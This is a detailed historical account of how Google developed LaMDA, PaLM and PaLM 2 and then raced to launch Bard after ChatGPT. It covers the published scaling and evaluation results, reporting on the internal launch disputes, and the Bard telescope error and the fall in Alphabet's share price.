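# From LaMDA to Gemini: how Google responded to ChatGPT, 2020–2023

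## What Google's papers show about LaMDA, PaLM and PaLM 2

### Background

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, it predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. What it learns is stored in its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. Developers usually pre-train the model on general text, then fine-tune it for a shorter time on chosen examples to shape how it behaves.

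On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model and open to anyone. Google had worked on conversational models for years but had not released one to the general public. Google's technical papers are the earliest evidence of how good those models were, and most of them predate the rivalry with OpenAI.

All these systems use the transformer, a design that also came from Google. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Earlier language networks were mostly recurrent, meaning that they processed a sentence one position at a time. Each step had to wait for the one before, so the work was hard to spread over many processors. The transformer processes all positions of a training text at once. For every token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the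 keys of the other tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key and softmax produces the weights. The team built the transformer for translation and trained the larger version in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Because the work ran in parallel, later teams could build far larger versions of it.

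Google had two laboratories that did so. Google Brain, based mainly in California, was its own research team. DeepMind was a London company that Google bought in 2014 and ran separately until April 2023, when it merged the two into Google DeepMind. Five dates mark the models in this story:

- January 2020: Google Brain describes Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters.
- January 2022: Google publishes the paper on LaMDA, with 137 billion.
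- April 2022: Google announces PaLM, with 540 billion.
- May 2023: Google announces PaLM 2 and keeps its size to itself.
- December 2023: Google announces Gemini, the merged laboratory's model family.

ChatGPT appeared in the gap between PaLM and PaLM 2.

### From Meena to LaMDA

Meena was a test of whether size alone could produce a chatbot that converses well. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained one network on 40 billion words of public social media conversation, without the hand-written rules and dialogue managers that other chatbots relied on. Human judges decided whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the other speaker had just said. The score was the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. It included specificity because a bot that answers every question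 with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" is judged sensible 70% of the time.

Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best of the other chatbots. More important for what came next, versions of Meena that were better at predicting the next token also got higher marks from the judges, in an almost linear relationship. If better prediction meant better conversation, a larger model was the obvious thing to try.

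LaMDA was about fifty times larger. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, pre-trained it on 1,024 of Google's own TPU v3 chips for 57.7 days. Half of the text was dialogue from public forums, and the rest was Wikipedia, programming pages and other web documents. The model trained on about 770 billion tokens, in three million steps of about 256,000 tokens each. This was little more than a quarter of the 2.81 trillion tokens in the corpus. By the team's count, the training took 3.55 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, slightly more than the 3.14 × 10²³ used for GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020. So before ChatGPT existed, Google had already trained a conversational model with at least as much computation as GPT-3.

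### How LaMDA composed a reply

The pre-trained LaMDA model generated 16 candidate replies, choosing each token at random from the 40 most likely. It then kept the reply with the highest score, based on probability adjusted for length. Fine-tuning replaced this selection step with one based more on the quality of the replies.

LaMDA rated its own replies. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, had labelled tens of thousands of replies by whether they were sensible, specific, interesting and safe. Thoppilan and colleagues trained the network to predict those labels as if they were the next token. When the network is given a conversation, a reply and the word "sensible", the probability it assigns to a "1" is its estimate that human raters would call the reply sensible. Rating a reply this way requires only a few extra tokens, since the network has already processed the conversation.

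Candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold dropped out. The rest competed on this sum:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The team gave sense triple weight because it worked well in practice. With invented numbers, a dull reply might rate 0.95 for sense, 0.3 for specificity and 0.1 for interest, and a livelier one 0.75, 0.6 and 0.4. Both total 3.25, because the livelier reply needs an extra 0.6 across specificity and interest to offset its 0.2 loss in sense. The team also used the same graders to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training text down to 800,000 good ones, then trained the model further on those.

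A reply can be sensible, specific and interesting but still false, and a model trained to imitate text will produce many such replies. A further round of fine-tuning therefore trained LaMDA to look up information. Crowdworkers provided the examples by researching the claims in LaMDA's replies and rewriting the replies with sources. After this training, instead of sending its first draft straight to the user, the model produced a further output that began with a marker for its recipient, either the user or a set of tools. Messages to the tools went to a calculator, a translator and a search system, and the results were added to the model's input. This process repeated until the model produced an output for the user or reached a limit on the number of rounds.

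One of the researchers asked LaMDA what it thought of the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian artist. LaMDA's draft reply praised them and said Gascoigne was among the artists who had inspired Miró. That cannot be right, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. The model then sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne" to the search system twice, because repeating a query brought up the next result. The second result mentioned that Gascoigne had practised ikebana, Japanese flower arrangement, before turning to sculpture. The final reply left out Miró and mentioned the flower arranging instead, with a link to the gallery page it came from.

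The search results didn't support the Miró story, though they didn't contradict it either, and LaMDA had learned to replace unsupported statements with supported ones. This behavior was useful but unreliable. In another published conversation, LaMDA correctly answered that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, but a few turns later said he had brought back samples of moon rock. In a third, it added two long numbers correctly, but when given a word problem about someone who has 184,624 apples and gives away 18,371, it answered that six were left and gave a link as the source.

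### What the crowdworkers found

The team had crowdworkers rate replies to fixed sets of conversations: 1,477 conversations for quality, 1,458 turns (some of them provocations) for safety, and 784 turns for factual support. Among replies that make claims about the world, groundedness is the share whose claims are supported by known sources. The columns compare the smallest and largest models, before and after fine-tuning.

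| Share of replies (%) | 2B, pre-trained only | 137B, pre-trained only | 2B, fine-tuned | 137B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 76.6 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 46.5 | 49.8 | 74.8 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 10.8 | 15.8 | 23.4 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 84.8 | 88.0 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Grounded | 45.0 | 57.9 | 53.0 | 73.2 |

Making LaMDA almost seventy times larger raised its safety score by about three points. Thoppilan and colleagues had expected this, because pre-training only rewards a model for predicting the next token, and the corpus contained both safe and unsafe text. Fine-tuning then added seven points at the same size. The small fine-tuned model beat the largest untuned one on every measure except groundedness, where a bigger network has more room to store facts. The labelled examples used for fine-tuning amounted to less than a thousandth of one percent of the pre-training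 data. Meena had suggested that size was the way to improve a model, but LaMDA showed that a modest amount of human labelling could bring improvements that size could not.

Even at its best scores, LaMDA gave many bad replies. More than a quarter of its replies that made claims about the world had no source to support them, and it included a citation in 65% of the replies that needed one. Nearly one in twenty replies failed the safety test, or about 70 of 1,458. These results were awkward for a company whose main business was answering questions. They are consistent with Google keeping LaMDA from the general public out of caution, but they can't establish its motive.

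### PaLM, and the model it should have been

Google built PaLM, a general-purpose model, to test how much increasing a model's size would improve it. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, described a training run on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, more than Google had used for any previous model. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, a later Google paper on medical questions, reports that PaLM was trained for one pass over 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia, code and social media conversation. About 22% of this text was in languages other than English and 5% was code.

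In Google's results from the spring of 2022, PaLM beat the earlier large models, including GPT-3 and LaMDA, on 28 of 29 standard English tests. Its arithmetic reasoning drew attention, as measured by GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems that each take several steps. The researchers put eight worked examples before the question, with the intermediate steps written out, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. PaLM then solved 58% of the problems. The previous best, 55%, came from a version of GPT-3 that had been trained on 7,500 such problems and used a calculator and a separate checking program. Children aged nine to twelve averaged 60%. On a set of 58 varied tasks, PaLM also did better than the average person who attempted them.

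By then the company also had evidence that PaLM was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. In March 2022, the month before the announcement, DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a study of how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The accepted advice at the time was to use ten times the computing to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the text. They found that the two should grow equally, by a little over three times each. They argued that the older advice was partly wrong because the earlier experiments had used one training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

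Their account of a model's prediction error, or loss, has three parts:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text. The computing budget C limits N and D jointly, since training takes about 6 × N × D operations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the fitted exponents α and β are nearly equal, and that when they are equal the loss is lowest where the two penalties match. The paper also gives the resulting ratio, D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on the budget. With α at 0.35 and B at 2.85 times A, the ratio is 20 tokens per parameter.

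DeepMind tested the idea on a large scale by training one new model, Chinchilla, with the same computing budget as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and was trained on about four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on an exam covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues conceded that this compared only one pair of large models, but the rule has held up. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the study, lists other teams that found parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, though one team found that better text lowers the ideal ratio of text to parameters.

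PaLM had 780 billion tokens for 540 billion parameters, a ratio of about 1.4. Its budget was therefore

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations,

which agrees with the figure in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Now spend the same budget at 20 tokens per parameter. D becomes 20N, so the budget equals 120 × N², and N comes out at roughly 145 billion parameters, with 2.9 trillion tokens of text. PaLM was nearly four times too large for its budget. LaMDA fell short as well, though it is hard to say by how much, because the published counts of its training tokens disagree: Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 674 billion, against the 770 billion that follows from LaMDA's own training steps. Even the highest count gives fewer than six tokens per parameter.

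PaLM's excess parameters did little visible harm to its test scores. It outscored Chinchilla on most tasks, though it was trained with more than four times the computing. The drawback would have come in use, because a model runs through its parameters for every token it writes. A version of PaLM with 145 billion parameters would have needed about a quarter of the computing for each reply. That hardly matters in a research paper, but this computing is a large part of the expense of running a chatbot with millions of users.

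### PaLM 2: smaller, and less open

Google applied this lesson to its next model, PaLM 2. The company's page on how it built the model, *PaLM 2*, lists "compute-optimal scaling" first among the changes. According to the page, this made the model smaller, faster to respond and less expensive to serve. Google announced the model on 10 May 2023 in *Introducing PaLM 2*, where it rejected the idea that bigger is simply better. PaLM 2 came in four sizes, the smallest light enough to run on a phone. Google used it in more than 25 products and features, including the chatbot Bard, which had originally run on LaMDA.

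PaLM 2 differed from PaLM in more than size. Its training text covered more than 100 human languages and included more code, mathematics and scientific papers. Google also changed the architecture and trained the model on a mixture of tasks. In *Google Research at I/O 2023*, Manyika and Dean (2023) also list instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many examples of requests and good responses. For Bard, they also credit reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI had used this method to train ChatGPT, but Google had not used it for LaMDA.

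It is hard to check how closely PaLM 2 followed the rule, because Google stopped publishing the numbers. The LaMDA paper had given the number of layers, the training steps and an estimate of the carbon emissions. For PaLM 2, TechCrunch reported at the launch, Google gave no parameter count and few details of the training, much as OpenAI had begun to do. Leaked figures appeared a week later in CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023), and Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* repeated its figure of 3.6 trillion tokens. The Memo's *Special Edition* (2023), a commentator's newsletter, put the model at 340 billion parameters and credited that number to CNBC too.

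If both figures are right, PaLM 2 had between ten and eleven tokens per parameter, more than seven times PaLM's ratio and about half of Chinchilla's. Perhaps a leaked number is wrong, or perhaps Google's own experiments pointed to a lower ratio for its improved text. Either way, the model shrank and its training text grew. When Gemini arrived that December, a DeepMind vice president told reporters it was "significantly" cheaper to serve than Google's earlier, larger models, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Alphabet unveils long awaited Gemini AI model* (2023). Developers have since deliberately exceeded Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes small models trained on far more text than that because they are cheap to run.

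### How far the scores can be trusted

In all these tests, Google's laboratories graded their own models. The LaMDA team was fairly frank about the weaknesses of its tests. The crowdworkers whom LaMDA beat on interestingness had little training and no incentive to write good replies. The raters were disproportionately aged 25 to 34, and the definition of safety was an American one. The quality test asked for a single reply to a conversation of at most three turns. Some of the faults that Thoppilan and colleagues reported, such as promising to answer later, trying to end the chat early or making up details about the user, would bother someone in a long conversation far more than a rater reading one reply.

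PaLM's scores come from sets of questions, with a few examples in the prompt. They are good evidence that Google had a strong general model seven months before ChatGPT, but weak evidence of how that model would have behaved in conversation with the public. The LaMDA and PaLM papers could not compare their models with ChatGPT, which did not exist yet, and the only OpenAI models they used for comparison were GPT-3 and its variants. The claim that LaMDA was "nearly as capable" as ChatGPT therefore needs other evidence, such as accounts from people who had used both.

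## What memos and insiders say about the delay and the "code red"

In early December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release, Google employees asked their leaders at a company-wide meeting whether this was "a missed opportunity", since Google had had LaMDA for a while. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, and Jeff Dean, long-time head of its AI research, replied that Google had similar capabilities but that a mistake would do it more harm because people have to trust its answers. The exchange comes from a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) reposted. Entrepreneur also quotes Dean as saying that the technology carried a "reputational risk" and that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup".

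Pichai and Dean could have compared the two systems, so their answer lends some support to the claim that LaMDA was nearly as capable as ChatGPT. But they were also defending their own decision to staff who suspected it was a mistake. Most others who explained the delay also had a position to defend, and most spoke after ChatGPT had shown how many faults the public would tolerate.

### The requests Google refused

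Meena began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal article from March 2023, which Fox Business also ran as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. OpenAI had recently given researchers a version of its language model GPT-2 while holding back a general release, and the Meena team wanted to do something similar. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, said Google's leadership refused because Meena didn't meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those principles in 2018, the year its employees revolted against a military contract. Some employees also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

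Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, then joined the project, which became LaMDA. He and De Freitas looked for other ways to release it, asking for access for outside researchers, a public demonstration, and a place in Google Assistant, the voice assistant that more than 500 million people used each month. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA. At Google's annual conference in May 2021, Pichai played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Researchers had put these together within days, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. Executives still refused to let the public try LaMDA.

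When the two researchers prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay but, according to the Journal's sources, did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose chatbots play characters such as Socrates. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

The refusals are well established. Nemade spoke on the record, and a Google spokesman agreed that the company had reviewed the chatbot many times and barred wider releases "for various reasons". *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report carried by Communications Today, cites three more people who said Google judged Meena too risky. Google's motive is less certain. Executives cited safety at least once, but Nemade left in 2020 and can't speak from experience about LaMDA's later years.

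### Test Kitchen and the Lemoine affair

In May 2022 Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an app that would let invited users try limited demonstrations of LaMDA. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the Journal that the company had also considered releasing a version of LaMDA at that month's conference. Lemoine had concluded from his conversations with LaMDA that it was sentient. He said Google dropped the release when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company.

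Lemoine then published some of the conversations. Google fired him, saying that his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its rules on employment and data security. At a conference that September, Pichai said that LaMDA was "not sentient by any stretch of the imagination" (Robison, 2022, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘broken’ Google Voice assistant proves that A.I*).

The story of the cancelled release depends on Lemoine's word, and it gives him a large role. Even if he is right, the affair explains only the last few months of the delay. By the end of 2021, Google had already turned down De Freitas and Shazeer, and both had left.

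### Why Google waited

The best evidence that safety mattered is an interview from four weeks before ChatGPT's release. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google research executive, told the Associated Press that Google did not want to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls". He did not think it would be "responsible for us to be the people driving that" (Fortune, 2023). Ghahramani was speaking for the company, but he wasn't making excuses for falling behind ChatGPT, because it had not yet been released.

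Pichai's explanation became more definite over time. In March 2023 Casey Newton and Kevin Roose asked him on their podcast, Hard Fork, how much safety had held Bard back and how much the product had. "It's tough to say," he answered, but he said Google had looked harder than users did at where such models go wrong (Newton and Roose, 2023, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*). In October 2025 he said, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", but that the chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT came out. By April 2026 he was describing the internal version of LaMDA as "a lot more toxic" and crediting Google with "a higher bar" for quality, which PPC Land traced to Google's years of measuring search results.

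Google's own safety tests of LaMDA give this some support. The claim that a launch was only months away is harder to accept, because in the autumn of 2022, when asked about uncontrolled access, Ghahramani answered "no, not at this stage".

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has been harsher. "We for sure messed up," said Brin (2025) in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford. He said that Google had underinvested and had not taken the technology as seriously as it should have "eight years ago", about when its researchers published the transformer. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* also quotes him as saying that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". This is closer to Dean's worry about reputation than to a worry about harm. Brin's claim of underinvestment conflicts with Pichai, who said two months earlier that Google had been investing in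 everything from chips to research teams. Brin is more believable than an executive defending a mistake because he was admitting one, though the admission carried little risk by then because Google had caught up.

Critics say Google was protecting its search business. Advertising brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an ad. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, made this argument to Grant and Metz of The New York Times in December 2022. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, told The Washington Post the following May (*Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*) that Google had not been cautious at all, only unwilling "to undermine their existing revenue streams". Both men had experience of the company and were by then running competitors to it.

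The US Justice Department took the same view in its antitrust case against Google's search business. Alba and Nylen (2023) explain in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* that the department had to show that Google had harmed consumers, and that deliberately delaying useful technology would count as harm. The department's lawyers pointed to how quickly Google moved once Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, put the technology behind ChatGPT into its Bing search engine. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that it had been "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology, because of "concerns about factuality and toxicity". He was testifying under oath, but for a company that could lose the case.

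The speed of Google's response shows that it could have released a chatbot earlier, but not why it waited. A company that had held back for safety and then decided to accept more risk would have moved just as fast. Neither Alba and Nylen nor the Journal cites a document in which an executive refuses a release to protect advertising. The Journal's sources did say that years of AI controversies had left executives afraid for both Google's reputation and its search advertising. The two are hard to separate for a search company, since people use the service, and see its ads, because they trust the answers.

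A more mundane possibility is that too many people at Google could say no. Roose said people inside the company had told him this, blaming politics and bureaucracy. A former employee told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), that engineers had trouble getting access to Google's most advanced models and often tried out ideas on other companies' models before looking for a way through the bureaucracy. This explanation is convenient for engineers whose projects stalled, and it blames no particular person. But two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for sensitive subjects and Google's cloud business. If so, the reviewers had less power to block a product than the engineers' complaints suggest. With LaMDA, the reported refusals came from executives.

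### Who declared the code red?

On 21 December 2022 Grant and Metz reported that ChatGPT had led "Google's management" to declare a "code red", which they compared to pulling the fire alarm. Citing an internal memo and an audio recording they had obtained, they reported that Pichai had joined a series of meetings on AI strategy and had upended the work of many groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google had reassigned people in research, in Trust and Safety (the department that deals with harmful content) and elsewhere to build AI products until its May conference.

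Other outlets passed on further details from the same reporting. Li's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* mentions plans to sell access to LaMDA through Google's cloud business and perhaps to limit prototypes to 500,000 users. One executive had warned that the AI "can make stuff up". According to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), Google might release early tools to small groups under lower trust and safety standards, with a warning about false or offensive output. Within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, then, Google was already discussing how much risk it could accept in a small, clearly labelled launch.

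On 20 January, Grant (2023) reported in *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* that Pichai had declared the code red. When Newton asked him about this on Hard Fork in March, Pichai said, "I did not issue a code red." He added that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one, and that he was "definitely" asking teams to move with urgency.

Pichai's denial contradicts the January report but not the December one, which named only "management". The December report cites a memo and a recording for what Pichai did, but gives no source for the phrase "code red". Perhaps a subordinate used the phrase and it spread. Pichai also had a reason to play it down, because he was telling the public that Google would be careful, and an emergency order would have made that harder to believe.

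There is good evidence of the pressure behind the "code red" label, whoever coined it. The Times reviewed a recording in which Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, told her staff about a meeting with Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer. Walker had told research and safety executives that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI. "This is the company priority," Gennai quoted him as saying. "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Gennai was relaying Walker's account of what Pichai wanted, but she was speaking to colleagues at the time, not to a reporter. The Decoder, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the order required generative AI to be in every major Google product with more than a billion users within months.

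Google also changed how it approved products. The Times reported on a presentation that described a "Green Lane" for faster reviews and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would take. When Newton and Roose asked about the Green Lane, Pichai said the aim was to remove bottlenecks and that Google's commitment to safety was unwavering.

### The founders return

Page and Brin had given up their daily roles in 2019 and had spent little time at Google since. In December 2022, at Pichai's invitation, they met with executives several times. Two people with knowledge of the meetings told Grant that the founders reviewed the AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to add chatbot features to search. Google was by then planning to unveil more than 20 AI products in 2023.

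Pichai confirmed on Hard Fork that he had called the founders and had "a few meetings" with them, and said that Brin had been spending time with the engineers. He presented their involvement as shared excitement and pointed out that both were active board members anyway. Brin was still involved in February 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" on recent projects including Gemini, while Page contributed on strategy. The "code red" label also lasted. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised his own alarm over Gemini 3, Goldman (2025) still wrote that Google had sounded a code red in 2022.

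### Bard in a hundred days

In March 2025, Wired published the most detailed account of how Google built Bard, based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. According to Wired, Google set a 100-day deadline for a competitor to ChatGPT and drafted about 100 people to build it. The team was short of computing power. James Manyika, a senior executive, had already advised Google to combine its two AI laboratories.

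The deadline fits the public dates. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, with an advertisement that contained an error about a telescope. It opened Bard to some users on 21 March. A hundred days earlier was 11 December, in the same month as the strategy meetings and reassignments.

Bard ran on what Pichai called a "lightweight and efficient version of LaMDA". He compared it to a souped-up Honda Civic in a race against more powerful cars, and said Google had chosen a smaller model to be careful. Google may also have had a less flattering reason. Wired reported a computing shortage, and a smaller model needs less computing power.

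About 80,000 employees tested Bard before the launch, according to Wired. Bloomberg saw screenshots of some of their comments. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote in an internal message group that Bard was "worse than useless" and added, "please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers contradicted each other or got simple facts badly wrong.

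These comments are better evidence than later memories because employees wrote them for each other before the launch. But they aren't a fair sample, because people share a chatbot's worst answers, and a few alarming answers among 80,000 testers are weak evidence of how often Bard failed. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had tested Bard enough and that it was safer than its competitors.

### Did Google overrule its own reviewers?

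Wired reports that Google shortened the responsibility review for Bard and overruled objections. The relaxation had begun months earlier. Bloomberg reports that Gennai told her group in December 2022 that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored products on several measures of readiness. Child safety still needed 100%, but for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she said "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Employees said leaders had also decided to call new products "experiments", hoping the public would forgive their faults.

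In March two members of Gennai's team submitted an evaluation of Bard. Two people familiar with the process told the Times the reviewers recommended blocking the launch, and that Gennai removed this recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources likewise said she overruled an evaluation that Bard wasn't ready.

Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected "inaccurate assumptions" and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google told Wired that no team with a role in approving the launch had recommended against it.

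Google's reply is consistent with the reviewers' story. If reviewers had no say over experiments, they had no role in approving the launch, and their recommendation would not count. By calling Bard an experiment, Google had changed both what it promised users and whose objections could stop the launch. Gennai effectively concedes that the reviewers gave an opinion on the launch, since she says they weren't supposed to give it.

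Whether her changes made the risks look smaller or larger remains in dispute. Only the two versions of the document could settle that, and neither the Times nor Bloomberg printed them. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers and the Times to 15, some of them from Microsoft. Most were anonymous, so the same unhappy reviewers may have spoken to both, which makes the number of sources less helpful than it appears.

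## What Bard's public launch showed: the telescope error, the share price and early use

Before anyone at Google argued over the March evaluation of Bard, the chatbot had already made its best-known mistake in public. Many retellings put the mistake in a live demonstration. Urbain (2025), in *In just one year, Google turns AI setbacks into dominance*, still places it "during its launch event". It was in an advertisement, which had been online for two days when Google held its event in Paris. The order matters because the mistake so often serves as the explanation for a fall in Alphabet's share price:

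- Monday 6 February 2023: Google announces Bard and posts a short animation of it answering a question.
- Tuesday 7 February: Microsoft presents a new version of Bing that uses OpenAI's technology. The astrophysicist Grant Tremblay points out Bard's mistake on Twitter.
- Wednesday 8 February: Reuters reports the mistake just before Google's Paris event, and Alphabet's shares fall.

The first two dates are easy to check. TechSpot's *Google AI chatbot Bard dishes up wrong answer in first demo* reproduces Google's post, and Neowin's *Google's Bard chatbot AI gets its facts wrong* reproduces Tremblay's.

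Google's announcement, *An important next step on our AI journey*, described Bard as an "experimental conversational AI service" that draws on information from the web. Only "trusted testers" could use it at first, with a wider release to follow within weeks. According to 9to5Google's *Google’s Bard unveil contains a mistake, furthering negative investor sentiment*, the only explicit example of Bard at work that Google showed that day contained the mistake.

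### What Bard got wrong

In the advertisement, a parent asked Bard which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, they could tell their nine-year-old about. Bard gave three answers, the last of which credited Webb with taking "the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system".

Such planets, called exoplanets, are hard to photograph because their stars are so much brighter. Astronomers first photographed one, 2M1207b, in 2004 with the Very Large Telescope in Chile. Some of the corrections were also wrong. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, wrote that Bard had called Webb the first telescope to *discover* an exoplanet, and that the Very Large Telescope had done so in 2004. But Bard's claim was about pictures, and astronomers had been detecting exoplanets without photographing them since the 1990s.

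Wired reported that the team under Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president who led work on Bard, thinks the chatbot misread NASA. The likely source is a post by NASA (2022), which opens with the words "For the first time" and reports that astronomers had photographed an exoplanet directly with Webb. This was a first for Webb, but a careless reader could take it to mean a first for any telescope. Kan (2023) reports in *No, That's Wrong* that the astronomer Bruce Macintosh, who had no stake in Bard, suggested much the same thing that week. The explanation is still a guess. Claims about famous telescopes often contain the word "first", so a language model could also have produced the sentence without misreading anything.

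If the guess is right, it exposes a weakness in how LaMDA checks its claims against search results, because a misread source seems to support a false claim. The answer was further down the same NASA post, which mentions that the Very Large Telescope had already photographed this planet and that Hubble had photographed others.

A few writers defended Bard's sentence as true but badly phrased. It would be true if "a planet" meant one particular planet that Webb was the first to photograph. Payload's *BardAI Incorrectly Answers JWST Question* proposed HIP 65426 b, the planet in NASA's post, but the earlier pictures of that planet rule it out. TechCabal's *How to lose $100 billion in one day, the Bard way* proposed LHS 475 b. But Webb had only measured how much of its star's light that planet blocks, and NASA's *Exoplanet LHS 475 b (Transmission Spectrum)* states that Webb has not captured a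 direct image of it. Neither planet makes the sentence true, and the nine-year-old the answer was meant for would have understood it in the false sense.

Executives, lawyers and press staff had checked the example before Google published it. People in those jobs look for statements that could offend someone or get the company sued, and a harmless-sounding line about astronomy gets past them unless somebody looks it up. Google responded that the mistake showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which it was starting that week with trusted testers outside the company, after it had already advertised Bard's answers.

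### Did the mistake cost $100 billion?

Bove (2023), in *A robot’s $100 billion error*, put the popular version in a headline on the day itself. The number is about right. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% during Wednesday's trading and closed at $99.37, down 7.68%, according to Muchoki, in *Alphabet (GOOGL) Shares Slide 7% as Analysts Disapprove of Google AI Event*. Bove valued the whole company at $1.27 trillion with the shares at about $99. Its value the evening before was therefore

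$1.27 trillion ÷ (1 − 0.0768) ≈ $1.376 trillion,

and the day's loss was about $106 billion. At the day's lowest price it had been closer to $124 billion.

On Thursday the shares fell by up to another 5.1%, and Bloomberg's *Alphabet's $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023) put the two-day loss at about $170 billion. That matches the two falls combined, which come to 12.4% of $1.376 trillion, so Bloomberg's figure is for Thursday's low point, not the close. Other accounts of Wednesday's fall are less accurate. Quartz gives the 9% as the closing fall. Olson (2023), in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, describes the shares as "balancing out by the day's close", perhaps because they barely moved in after-hours trading.

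It is much harder to establish whether the mistake caused the loss. In the report that TechCentral carried, Reuters blamed both the inaccurate advertisement and a company event that "failed to dazzle", and said they fed worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. CNBC's *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google's A.I. event* (2023) mentioned only the event in its headline. An analyst quoted in Bloomberg's *Alphabet falls most in three months on Bard accuracy concerns* (2023) had already found Monday's announcement "underwhelming".

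Investors had several reasons to dislike the Paris event. Most of the presentation was about new features for Google's image search, maps and translation. Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of search, showed a few slides about Bard but did not say how or when it would become part of the search engine. Another speaker had forgotten the phone needed for a demonstration, according to Mezha. The day before, Microsoft had told its audience that a version of the new Bing was already available to the public.

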